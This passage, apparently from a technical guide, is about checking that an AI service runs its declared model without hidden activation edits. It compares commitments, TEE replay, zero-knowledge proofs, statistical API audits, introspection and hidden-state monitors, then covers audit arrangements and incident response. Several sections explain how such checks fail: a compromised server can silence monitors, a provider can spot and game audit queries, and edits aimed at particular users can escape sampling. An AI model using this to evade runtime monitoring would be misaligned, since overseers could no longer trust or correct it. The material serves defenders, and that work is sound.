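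The main objection to fingerprints also applies to TensorCommitments. Baser and colleagues state that a commitment does not establish where the committed numbers came from. If the server samples its words at random, the verifier still has to check the sampling. The method also needs a one-time setup involving secret numbers that everyone must then discard, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The verifier recomputes numbers from the weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot do the verification alone.

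### Rechecking a closed model inside a TEE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system released in March 2026 for verifying closed models. AFTUNE runs the verifier in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's premises. The TEE can read the weights, but the customer receives only the result of the check.

AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. As the model runs, the server records the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends the customer a digest of each. The customer later selects a block. The TEE loads its weights and recorded input, recomputes its output, and checks that the result matches the recorded output within a tolerance for rounding. The recorded activations must also match their digests exactly, which shows that nobody has changed them since the server sent the digests.

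Each recorded boundary is both the output of one block and the input of the next, so there is no unrecorded gap in which a hook could alter the activations. AttestLLM does leave such a gap because it tests copies of layers separately. The chain begins with the customer's input and a digest of the weights that the provider published in advance.

The costs for a single request depended on the size of the blocks:

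| Model | Layers per block | Added response time | Storage | Time to check a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 seconds |

These records are much larger than fingerprints. A service with a million such requests a day would store about 0.8 to 3.8 terabytes daily, so it would probably delete most records after a short time. Customers might then be unable to check old answers.

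Smaller blocks add overhead but are more likely to expose an edit at one layer. With four layers per block, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B form eight blocks, so one random check has a one-in-eight chance of covering the affected block. If the edit affects every answer and the customer checks one block in each of 20 answers, the chance of checking the affected block at least once is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. An edit that affects only one answer would usually go undetected unless the customer checked all eight blocks. Jin and colleagues also stress that the provider must send its digests before it can learn which blocks the customer will choose.

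Direct tests of altered activations showed that detecting tampering depends on numerical precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. In many configurations, its rounding differences were about as large as the smallest activation changes that altered the model's prediction, so no threshold could separate tampering from correct runs without many false alarms. With 32-bit numbers, rounding differences were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and even the smallest changes that altered the prediction exceeded them in every configuration.

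Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking inference. But their experiments use bfloat16 by default, so the response times above probably do not include the extra time that 32-bit precision would take. Using 32-bit numbers also doubles the memory needed for weights and activations, and a large commercial service may be unwilling to pay for the extra memory.

In *The Blind Spots of Detection* (November 2026), Shi, Huang and colleagues found that checks that tolerate benign numerical differences can also accept harmful deviations or blame them on the wrong machine. Operators should therefore try to reduce benign variation before they set a threshold. Cankaya's bit-for-bit matches suggest that an operator who controls both machines may need no tolerance.

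### What a zero-knowledge proof would establish

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let a customer confirm an answer without the weights, a GPU or a TEE. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. Software translates the model's arithmetic into a very long list of equations. A multiplication of 3 by x, for instance, becomes the requirement that y − 3x = 0.
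3. The server runs the model and keeps the intermediate numbers, which must satisfy every equation.
4. The server computes a short proof that it has such numbers for the committed weights, this prompt and this answer.
5. The customer checks the proof, which reveals neither the weights nor the activations.

Checking a result can take much less computation than recomputing it, because a random test will expose nearly any error. Suppose a server claims that multiplying matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), gives C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). The customer can pick a random vector, say (1, 1), and multiply it by B and then by A, which gives (8, 18). Multiplying the same vector by C also gives (8, 18), so the check passes. If someone changed the first number in C to 5, the result would be (9, 18) and the check would fail. For large matrices, this takes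 far less work than multiplying A by B. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, with enough randomness that a false result has almost no chance of passing.

If the equations specify that nothing is added to layer 13's output, a run in which a hook added a steering vector there does not satisfy them. The server could not produce a valid proof for an answer that only the edited model would give. Unlike the spot checks in TensorCommitments and AFTUNE, the proof covers every operation, so editing a single answer would be no harder to detect than editing all of them.

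The proof covers only what the equations include. A hidden system prompt would pass verification if the operator treated it as part of the private input, so the customer also needs a commitment to the full prompt. The equations must also include the sampler and a seed that the server did not choose. Like attestation, a proof cannot show that the declared model is harmless.

The obstacle has been the cost of producing proofs. Karvonen and colleagues collected figures from 2024 and 2025:

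| System | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for the proof, per forward pass |
| A general-purpose compiler by Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 2,646 seconds per token |

At zkLLM's speed, the commitments for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days and the proofs another 18. Checking took only about 4 seconds according to Baser and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison reuses zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds. These timings are historical, and current measurements on the model in question would be a better basis for deciding whether to use proofs. In November 2026, though, Shi and colleagues still described the overhead as prohibitive for modern language models.

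That judgement applies to proving every answer in a busy service. The sorting assistant's one-word answer takes only one forward pass, and the operator can prove it later if it kept the request and committed to the weights beforehand. For a model like the one zkLLM tested, the proof would take about half an hour even on the 2024 figures. This would be far too slow for routine use, but it might be reasonable for a rejected applicant who wants evidence that nobody tampered with the decision.

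## Tests from outside the service and detectors inside the model

The rejected applicant can get a proof only if the operator agrees to produce one. Without that help, a customer can still query the service and study its answers. The operator can also add a detector that reads the model's activations as it runs, or ask the model whether anything is wrong. Either kind of evidence is weaker than a replay, but it may be all that is available, and collecting it alongside a replay usually takes few extra resources.

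### How many answers a comparison takes

The simplest outside test counts one behaviour. Suppose a customer suspects that an assistant recommends a certain brand in 52% of its answers, when the declared model would do so in 50%. The customer collects n answers from the service and n from a trusted reference, and compares the two rates. Both will vary by chance, so the customer has to decide how much error to accept. At 5% significance, the test wrongly reports a difference between identical systems 5% of the time. At 80% power, it detects the real difference 80% of the time. The number of answers needed from each system is then:

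n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.52, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 answers from each system.

| Expected rate | Rate in the service | Answers from each system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 380 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 |
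| 50% | 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | About 39,200 |

Halving the difference between the two rates quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Detecting the small edit to the sorting assistant, which lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.665 to 0.646, would take more than 9,000 answers from each system. A customer who already knows the correct rate exactly needs about half as many answers from the service and none from a second system.

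### Comparing whole answers

Customers often don't know which behaviour to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the complete texts instead. Their test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two have the same token or character. If the service and the reference are the same model, an answer from one should match an answer from the other as often as two answers from the same system match each other. The difference is called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD:

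MMD = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them)

The larger edit to the sorting assistant swaps the probabilities of "approve" and "refer". With this edit, two answers from the same system agree 51.0% of the time, and two answers from different systems agree 33.4% of the time. The MMD is 0.510 + 0.510 − 2 × 0.334, or about 0.35. The auditor can test whether chance could produce a value that large by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recomputing the MMD after each shuffle.

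In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a completely different model would have been.

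Asking the same question ten times doesn't look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider might recognise the audit and behave well during it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and draw their prompts from real conversations:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
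2. A trusted copy of the model writes 100 answers to each prompt.
3. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's 100. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73.

The 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the declared model, and they tend to bunch if it runs something else. Unlike Token-DiFR, the method needs no shared random seed, but it requires the model's weights, so customers can only test open models.

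Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model and averaged the test's power over all shares, so a perfect score would be 1. The test scored 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden system prompts that disabled a model's safeguards, and 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit compression. Against 8-bit compression it scored only 0.05 to 0.13, and the MMD test was about as weak. A test like this would probably detect an activation edit that changes answers as drastically as a jailbreaking prompt, but probably not one that changes them as little as 8-bit compression.

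### Two successors from 2026

Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperatures, penalise repeated words, or add a standard system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated both older tests to tolerate a range of such settings and ran them with 200 requests. On short answers, neither test could then detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

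API-TAIL measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, in standard deviations from what is typical. It finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one of the four test conditions, the method raised an alarm if there were more than 7 such answers out of 200. Across 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst, with a detection rate of at most 7%, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers.

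API-TAIL suits a service that gives occasional, clearly wrong answers. An activation edit that shifts every answer a little might look like an unusual temperature, which API-TAIL is designed not to flag. It does flag some shifts of this kind. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged an endpoint that adds its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues did not test steering.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a service has changed since an earlier date. Its method, B3IT, works on closed models because it doesn't need their weights. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, a tiny change breaks the tie. If one of two equal logits falls by 0.05, the other token's probability rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature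 of 1, but to 99% at 0.01.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. About three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints in the study had at least one border input. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and each later check collects only three per input.

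B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 on small open models that Chauvin and colleagues had altered by known amounts, at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The MMD test achieved 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider, which had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

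Some services make outside tests easier by returning the probabilities of their tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them on request. From these probabilities, the paper's method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

B3IT's experiments and theory do not cover steering directly. But adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as changing a stored bias. Because B3IT is sensitive to small changes in stored weights, it has a fair chance of detecting an edit that is always on. It would miss an edit that was already there when the auditor recorded the baseline.

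### Edits that never enter the sample

An edit may be active only for certain users or topics. If it affects a share s of the audited requests, the overall difference shrinks to s times its size, and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1/s². Suppose the brand preference rises from 50% to 52% on only one request in ten. The overall rate is then 50.2%, and detecting that takes about 980,000 answers from each system instead of 9,800.

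An auditor who guesses the right topic can restrict the test to it and get back to 9,800. B3IT's single-token prompts are particularly unlikely to trigger an edit tied to a topic. Guessing the topic does not help if the edit depends on who is asking. An auditor with a new account could send a million prompts and get only correct answers while the edit affected one newspaper's staff.

The best sample is therefore the traffic the customer cares about, sent from the customer's own account. The rank-based test can use this traffic because it needs only one answer per prompt. Even a clear difference would not identify the cause, because Camargo's proposition applies to any number of answers.

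### Asking the model

A detector inside the runtime can read the activations, so it does not need to wait for an edit to change the text. The most unusual candidate is the model itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, in which Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations and then asked whether they detected one. Lindsey added a steering vector for a known concept in some trials and nothing in others.

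Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the right layer and strength. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written any text from which it could infer the concept, so the report had to depend on its activations. By contrast, a model that has already written three sentences about bridges can infer from its own text that something is pushing it towards bridges.

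Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models often embellish. When a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", nobody can check whether that description matches anything happening inside the model.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the effect in open models, with no false positives under the standard prompt. Detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B varied greatly by concept, and was below 32% for 258 of the 500 concepts. The version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the finished assistant, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. The model may therefore have usable information about an injection that training makes it less likely to report.

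When the prompt did not mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, the model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. This is closer to ordinary service, where users' prompts don't explain activation steering.

Two other papers dispute what the reports mean. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying it, and that they tend to guess common, concrete words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or just react to an irregularity. A defender could use either ability, but a model that only reacts to irregularities might also react to strange but harmless prompts. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on unusual prompts as well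 as ordinary ones.

### Training a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained the ability directly. They fine-tuned seven open models on examples with and without an injected concept, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 others:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Named the concept after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
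| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model raised a false alarm in this test's 125 clean trials, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. When the researchers moved the injection to different positions in the prompt, Gemma's false-positive rate was between 4% and 6%.

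The detector also catches a narrower range of edits than the table suggests. It worked well on vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but detected almost none that pointed elsewhere, even when they were the same size. Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to recognise one family of vectors rather than anomalies in general. The detector also missed very weak edits.

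Training made the models less capable, Gemma more so than the Qwen models. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength preserved detection and brought the scores back up to 58.0% and 33.2%.

The trained models were also easier to steer. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also reduced safety even without steering, raising the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%.

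An operator would probably not want to deploy such a model. Even with a harmless version, somebody would have to ask the question. A "no" applies only to the run in which the model gives it, so a security engineer who asks about injected thoughts would miss an edit that is active only for job applications. The model might also report an edit that the operator had approved.

### LCF, a monitor that reads hidden states

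A conventional monitor can check every request without asking the model anything. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, present one called LCF, which measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next. They propose that these changes follow a regular pattern for ordinary prompts, and that a prompt that diverts the model towards bad behaviour disturbs the pattern somewhere.

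LCF works on the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each layer it takes the difference between the new activation and the previous one:

δ = h⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ⁱ⁾

It then compares every number in δ with the mean and standard deviation of that number on clean examples. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has 0.01. A shift of 0.05 is half a standard deviation in the first and five in the second, so LCF gives far more weight to the second. It combines the deviations into one score per layer, then combines the layer scores into one score for the prompt, adjusting for how neighbouring layers tend to vary together. If the final score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a safe refusal.

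The operator needs about 200 clean examples to calibrate LCF. The operator scores each example against the others, then sets the threshold so that about 10% of clean examples would exceed it. LCF needs no second model and no examples of attacks, and it changed the speed of the service by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against three threats:

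| Threat | Result |
|---|---|
| Backdoors (hidden behaviours from training that a trigger sets off) | On average 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts still succeeded, leaving out two models that misbehaved even without the trigger |
| Jailbreaks | LCF flagged 62% to 100%, depending on the technique and model |
| Prompt injections written as ordinary text | LCF flagged 100% |

In all three of these threats, the software computes each layer correctly and the problem comes from the prompt or the weights, so none of them is an activation edit. LCF might well detect steering, because a vector added between two layers becomes part of δ, and a large one would stand out from normal variation. But no published result shows how large it would have to be. LCF also stops measuring once the model begins generating text, so it cannot detect a change that starts later. Like Copilot, it must be calibrated on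 a clean system.

A more immediate problem is that LCF blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests. In the replay example, where 1,000 of a million answers are altered, a false-positive rate of 15% would produce about 150,000 false alarms. LCF could still help choose which requests to replay first, but refusing every flagged request would annoy many users.

### A detector inside the suspect process

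Min and colleagues intend LCF to run with the model inside the provider's inference software. Anyone who can attach an unapproved hook there can probably also raise LCF's threshold, discard its alarms, or change what it reads, as the rootkit FU did to GhostBuster. The absence of an alarm is therefore very weak evidence that the process has not been compromised.

An alarm on another machine still relies on numbers from the suspect process, so moving only the alarm is not enough. Attestation and runtime checks can protect the monitor's code, as they do fingerprinting code, but replay is a better safeguard. Since LCF's score depends only on the model and the prompt, a trusted copy of the model can recompute it for a sample of requests. If the live score differs from the recomputed one by more than rounding can explain, somebody should investigate, even if both scores are below the threshold.

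Asking the model has the same weakness in a more severe form. The edited activations help produce the model's report about them, and the report then passes through the sampler and the serving code like any other answer. In another of Lindsey's experiments, an activation edit changed the model's account of its own behaviour. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations.

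A model's report that it has been edited can still be useful. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that a run is edited, and the model reports 20% of edits and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean runs. A report then raises the chance of an edit to about 17%, which is ample reason to replay the request, while the absence of a report lowers it only to 0.8%. These figures assume that the edit doesn't affect the model's reporting, which the operator can't confirm by asking the model.

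## Choosing checks and handling an alarm

A model's report that it has been edited is useful mainly to someone who can replay the request. Most other checks also depend on access, so a defender should first establish whether they can reach the servers, the weights, or only the answers. They also need to decide how capable an adversary to plan for.

### RAND's five levels

The American research institute RAND published a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five security levels should withstand a stronger attacker than the one before:

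| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND designed the levels to prevent theft of weights. Tampering can be easier than theft, since it may only require inserting a few lines of code, while a thief has to extract a very large file. The levels are still convenient for describing adversaries. An operator that worries about its own staff should plan for at least level 3. The budgets are only a rough guide, since TEE.fail used cheap equipment.

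Signed releases, tight deployment rights and some replay are probably enough against the first two levels. Defending against level 3 requires dividing duties between people. An adversary at level 4 or 5 might recruit two employees or compromise a hardware supplier, so an operator should not rely on any single check.

### A laboratory that serves its own model

A laboratory has the weights, the code, the servers and the logs, so it can use every kind of check. A sensible order would be:

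1. *Sign a manifest for each release with two people's keys.* This is cheap, and most later checks compare something with the manifest. It also makes the easier kinds of tampering, such as rewriting the system prompt, harder for one person to do.
2. *Replay a random sample of answers.* Replay needs only a few spare machines, and it can detect the effect of an edit even if nobody had thought of the route by which it arrived.
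3. *Attest servers at launch, and load code only from the measured image.* This can expose the wrong software even if it would alter one answer in a million, which random replay would almost certainly miss. It comes third because the laboratory may have to rebuild its images and move to confidential virtual machines.
4. *Recheck the weights and log hook settings while servers run.* These checks cover the weeks between launches.
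5. *Fingerprint activations for the most sensitive requests.* Fingerprints help with edits too small to change many words.

A laboratory with few security staff should get the first two checks working well before adding the others, because an alarm does little good if nobody investigates it.

A harmful edit that the laboratory itself had approved would still pass all five.

### Who holds the runtime, the reference and the logs

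The checks also fail if one engineer can change the live server, the trusted copy and the records. The threats to deployed applications listed in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include tampering with the runtime environment and with telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends to its monitors. Someone who could do both could make a change and remove the evidence.

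Suppose a laboratory splits the work among three teams. The serving team runs the live servers. The reference team keeps the approved images and the trusted copy. The records team runs the machine that logs requests and chooses which ones to replay. No account, including an administrator's, has rights in more than one team's systems.

If a serving engineer changes the strength of a steering vector, replay should show mismatches. If someone on the reference team alters the trusted copy, correct servers will fail the comparison. If someone on the records team deletes entries, the ledger will no longer match the digests that the other teams saved. Hiding an edit would generally take two people, one to make the change and another to make the same change to the trusted copy or keep the affected answers out of the sample.

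A company with four engineers can't staff three teams, but it could send a digest of its logs to a customer or auditor every hour and keep the trusted copy in a cloud account that nobody with deployment rights can open.

The monitoring systems need protection too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking with permission) some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

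### A company that rents an open-weight model

Suppose a bank pays a provider to run an open-weight model. The bank cannot inspect the provider's servers, but it can download the same weights and build its own trusted copy.

The bank should first check its download against the publisher's digest. It should also get the number format, conversation template, system prompt and sampler settings in writing. Without these, it may mistake a harmless difference for tampering, which can easily happen when a template is outdated.

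It can then run the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues on 100 of its own prompts, sent from its usual account. The trusted copy must generate 10,000 answers for comparison, which is a modest job for one rented machine. The test can detect a different model or a drastic edit, and it doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

Next, the bank should ask to set the sampling seed for each request, which would let it replay answers. Replay takes less compute than generation, so a bank with a few thousand requests a day could check every answer. The checks would then include every answer affected by an edit aimed only at the bank.

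Attestation comes last because it requires the most from the provider, which has to run confidential virtual machines and supply reports for both the machine and the GPU. If the provider already offers attestation, the bank should use it from the start. Unlike the other checks, it can reveal unapproved software before the bank sends a prompt.

None of these checks would detect an alteration in the publisher's own version of the model file. Attestation also gives the bank little protection against a provider that can open its own hardware in private.

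### An outside auditor

An auditor's options depend on the agreement with the operator. The auditor should first agree on a claim precise enough to test, such as "every customer received release 12 between March 1 and March 31". The operator then commits to its records by handing over their digests before the auditor chooses which answers to replay and which servers must produce attestation reports.

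The ledger might leave out some requests. To test this, the auditor can send requests through ordinary customer accounts and later look for them in the ledger.

The auditor can also test the operator's staff. With management's permission, someone makes harmless test edits on private servers without telling the monitoring team, and the auditor counts how many the team finds. Even if the team finds all of 20 test edits, its true detection rate could be as low as about 86% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to edits like the ones in the test.

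An audit of this kind still does not cover changes made between visits, unless the operator keeps sending digests and the auditor keeps replaying samples. If the auditor works only on machines the operator supplies, an insider or intruder who controls those machines could corrupt the reference as well.

### What evaluators can now reach

Two laboratories have recently given outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Mercer's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls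 within those categories.

These terms differ greatly from those of a METR review published the same month. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

METR has already used its greater access to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A runtime audit on similar terms might produce a trustworthy verdict that readers could not check.

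OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. It includes model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. An auditor could use much of this to check a runtime, but the four assessments have other subjects:

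- Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, all concerned with models subverting their alignment or control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitors again.
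- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review internal alignment evaluations for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

Runtime integrity is not the stated subject of any of these evaluations. METR's work at Anthropic may be broad enough to include it, but the November assessment was about something else. A customer should therefore not treat any of these evaluations as evidence that the live service runs the declared model without undeclared edits.

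The restrictions would also matter in a search for an insider. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who noticed a colleague's undeclared change might not want to report it that way. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

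These terms may change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Evaluators could ask now for runtime records, a random sample of live requests and their own reference machine.

Evaluators who hold such material will attract intruders too. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. An auditor should keep only digests where those are enough and leave users' prompts with the operator.

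### Checks against each kind of tampering

The same check can be strong against an intruder and useless against an altered file:

| Check | Insider | Intruder | Altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest signed by two people | Stops one person acting alone, but not two together | Helps if the signing keys are out of reach | Fails if the file was bad before signing |
| Attestation at launch | Exposes unapproved software, but not an approved edit | Exposes software changed before launch | Exposes changes made after signing, if measured code checks the file |
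| Runtime checks | Expose some new code and changed weights; settings need their own log | The same, unless the intruder controls the checker | Expose only changes made after approval |
| Replay | Works if the insider cannot alter the reference or the records | Works under the same condition | Works only with a clean copy |
| Activation fingerprints | Expose smaller edits than replay, under the same condition | The same, if the fingerprinting code is intact | Work only with a clean copy |
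| Statistical tests from outside | Expose large or constant changes | The same | Work only with a clean copy or an earlier baseline |
| Detectors inside the model | Give a reason to investigate | Are easy to silence from inside the server | May respond, if calibrated on a clean copy |

The checks are weakest in the last column, because most of them treat the approved file as correct. An operator who installs other people's models should put more effort into checking where files come from and keep older copies for comparison.

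### From an alarm to a cause

The US standards agency NIST revised its incident-response guidance in April 2025. The new version, SP 800-61 Revision 3, follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). NIST leaves detailed procedures to each organisation because technologies differ so much, but it tells investigators to protect the integrity of incident data, track where the data came from, and record their own actions.

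Suppose replay flags twelve of the sorting assistant's answers in one afternoon. Someone outside the serving team should lead the investigation, because a member of that team may be responsible.

The first step is to preserve evidence. The records team suspends deletion of the flagged requests and copies their seeds, release numbers and batch sizes. The serving team sends new applications to other servers but leaves the suspect server running, because a restart would erase its memory and anything attached there. Investigators then save the memory, the list of hooks and their settings, and a fresh attestation report. They give digests of these to a second team. On a confidential virtual machine, the tool that saves the memory must already be in the approved image. If the other servers might have the same fault, people should decide the applications until the investigators know more.

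The investigators next replay the twelve requests on a second stack, with different serving software and preferably another maker's chips. They allow for ordinary rounding differences and compare all three results:

| Result | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The trusted copy and the second stack agree, and the live server differs | The live server |
| The live server and the second stack agree, and the trusted copy differs | The trusted copy |
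| The live server and the trusted copy now agree, and the second stack differs | An intermittent fault, or a change that both of the first two share |
| All three differ | Settings, or an incorrect record of the request |

Investigators then list everything that differs between the live server and the manifest, including driver versions and hook settings, and test one difference at a time on an isolated copy. This testing is easy to skip after a dramatic discovery such as an unapproved hook, but they should still remove only the hook and replay the requests again. If the mismatches continue, the hook did not cause them, or was not the only cause.

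The results should let investigators sort the cause into one of four groups. If the cause is benign variation, the mismatches disappear when the chips, software and batch size are the same. A bug will usually appear on a clean machine running the declared software, though an intermittent one may take many attempts to reproduce. An undeclared change is a difference from the manifest that affects the answers, and it may be only a repair that nobody recorded. To call such a change tampering, investigators also need evidence that somebody acted without authority, such as a forged approval or a deleted log entry.

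A check can detect a difference without identifying its cause, and even when the cause is known, the person responsible may not be. For example, a deployment log may show that an engineer's account installed the hook, but a thief with the engineer's password would leave the same entry. The incident report should give separate levels of confidence for what changed, why the answers differed and who was responsible. Sometimes it should list one of these as unknown, at least at first. Anthropic needed weeks to explain its 2025 faults, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

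Investigators also need to know when the edit began. If it has been active ever since and they have 64 days of records, they can replay records from the middle day, rule out half the period, and repeat, finding the starting date in six rounds. But if the edit alters only one answer in a thousand, they need to replay about 3,000 records from each day they check to have a 95% chance of including an altered answer.

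To recover, the operator should rebuild the server from reviewed source code rather than from the last saved image, which may contain the same change. The operator should also replace any exposed keys and replay every application since the starting date. It should then tell applicants whose results would have been different and give them a new decision.

### Keeping prompts without keeping everything

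That search works only if the operator has kept users' prompts, which may contain medical histories, legal problems or trade secrets. A store of prompts is also a new target for intruders. An operator can reduce the risk in several ways, but each one limits what an investigation can do.

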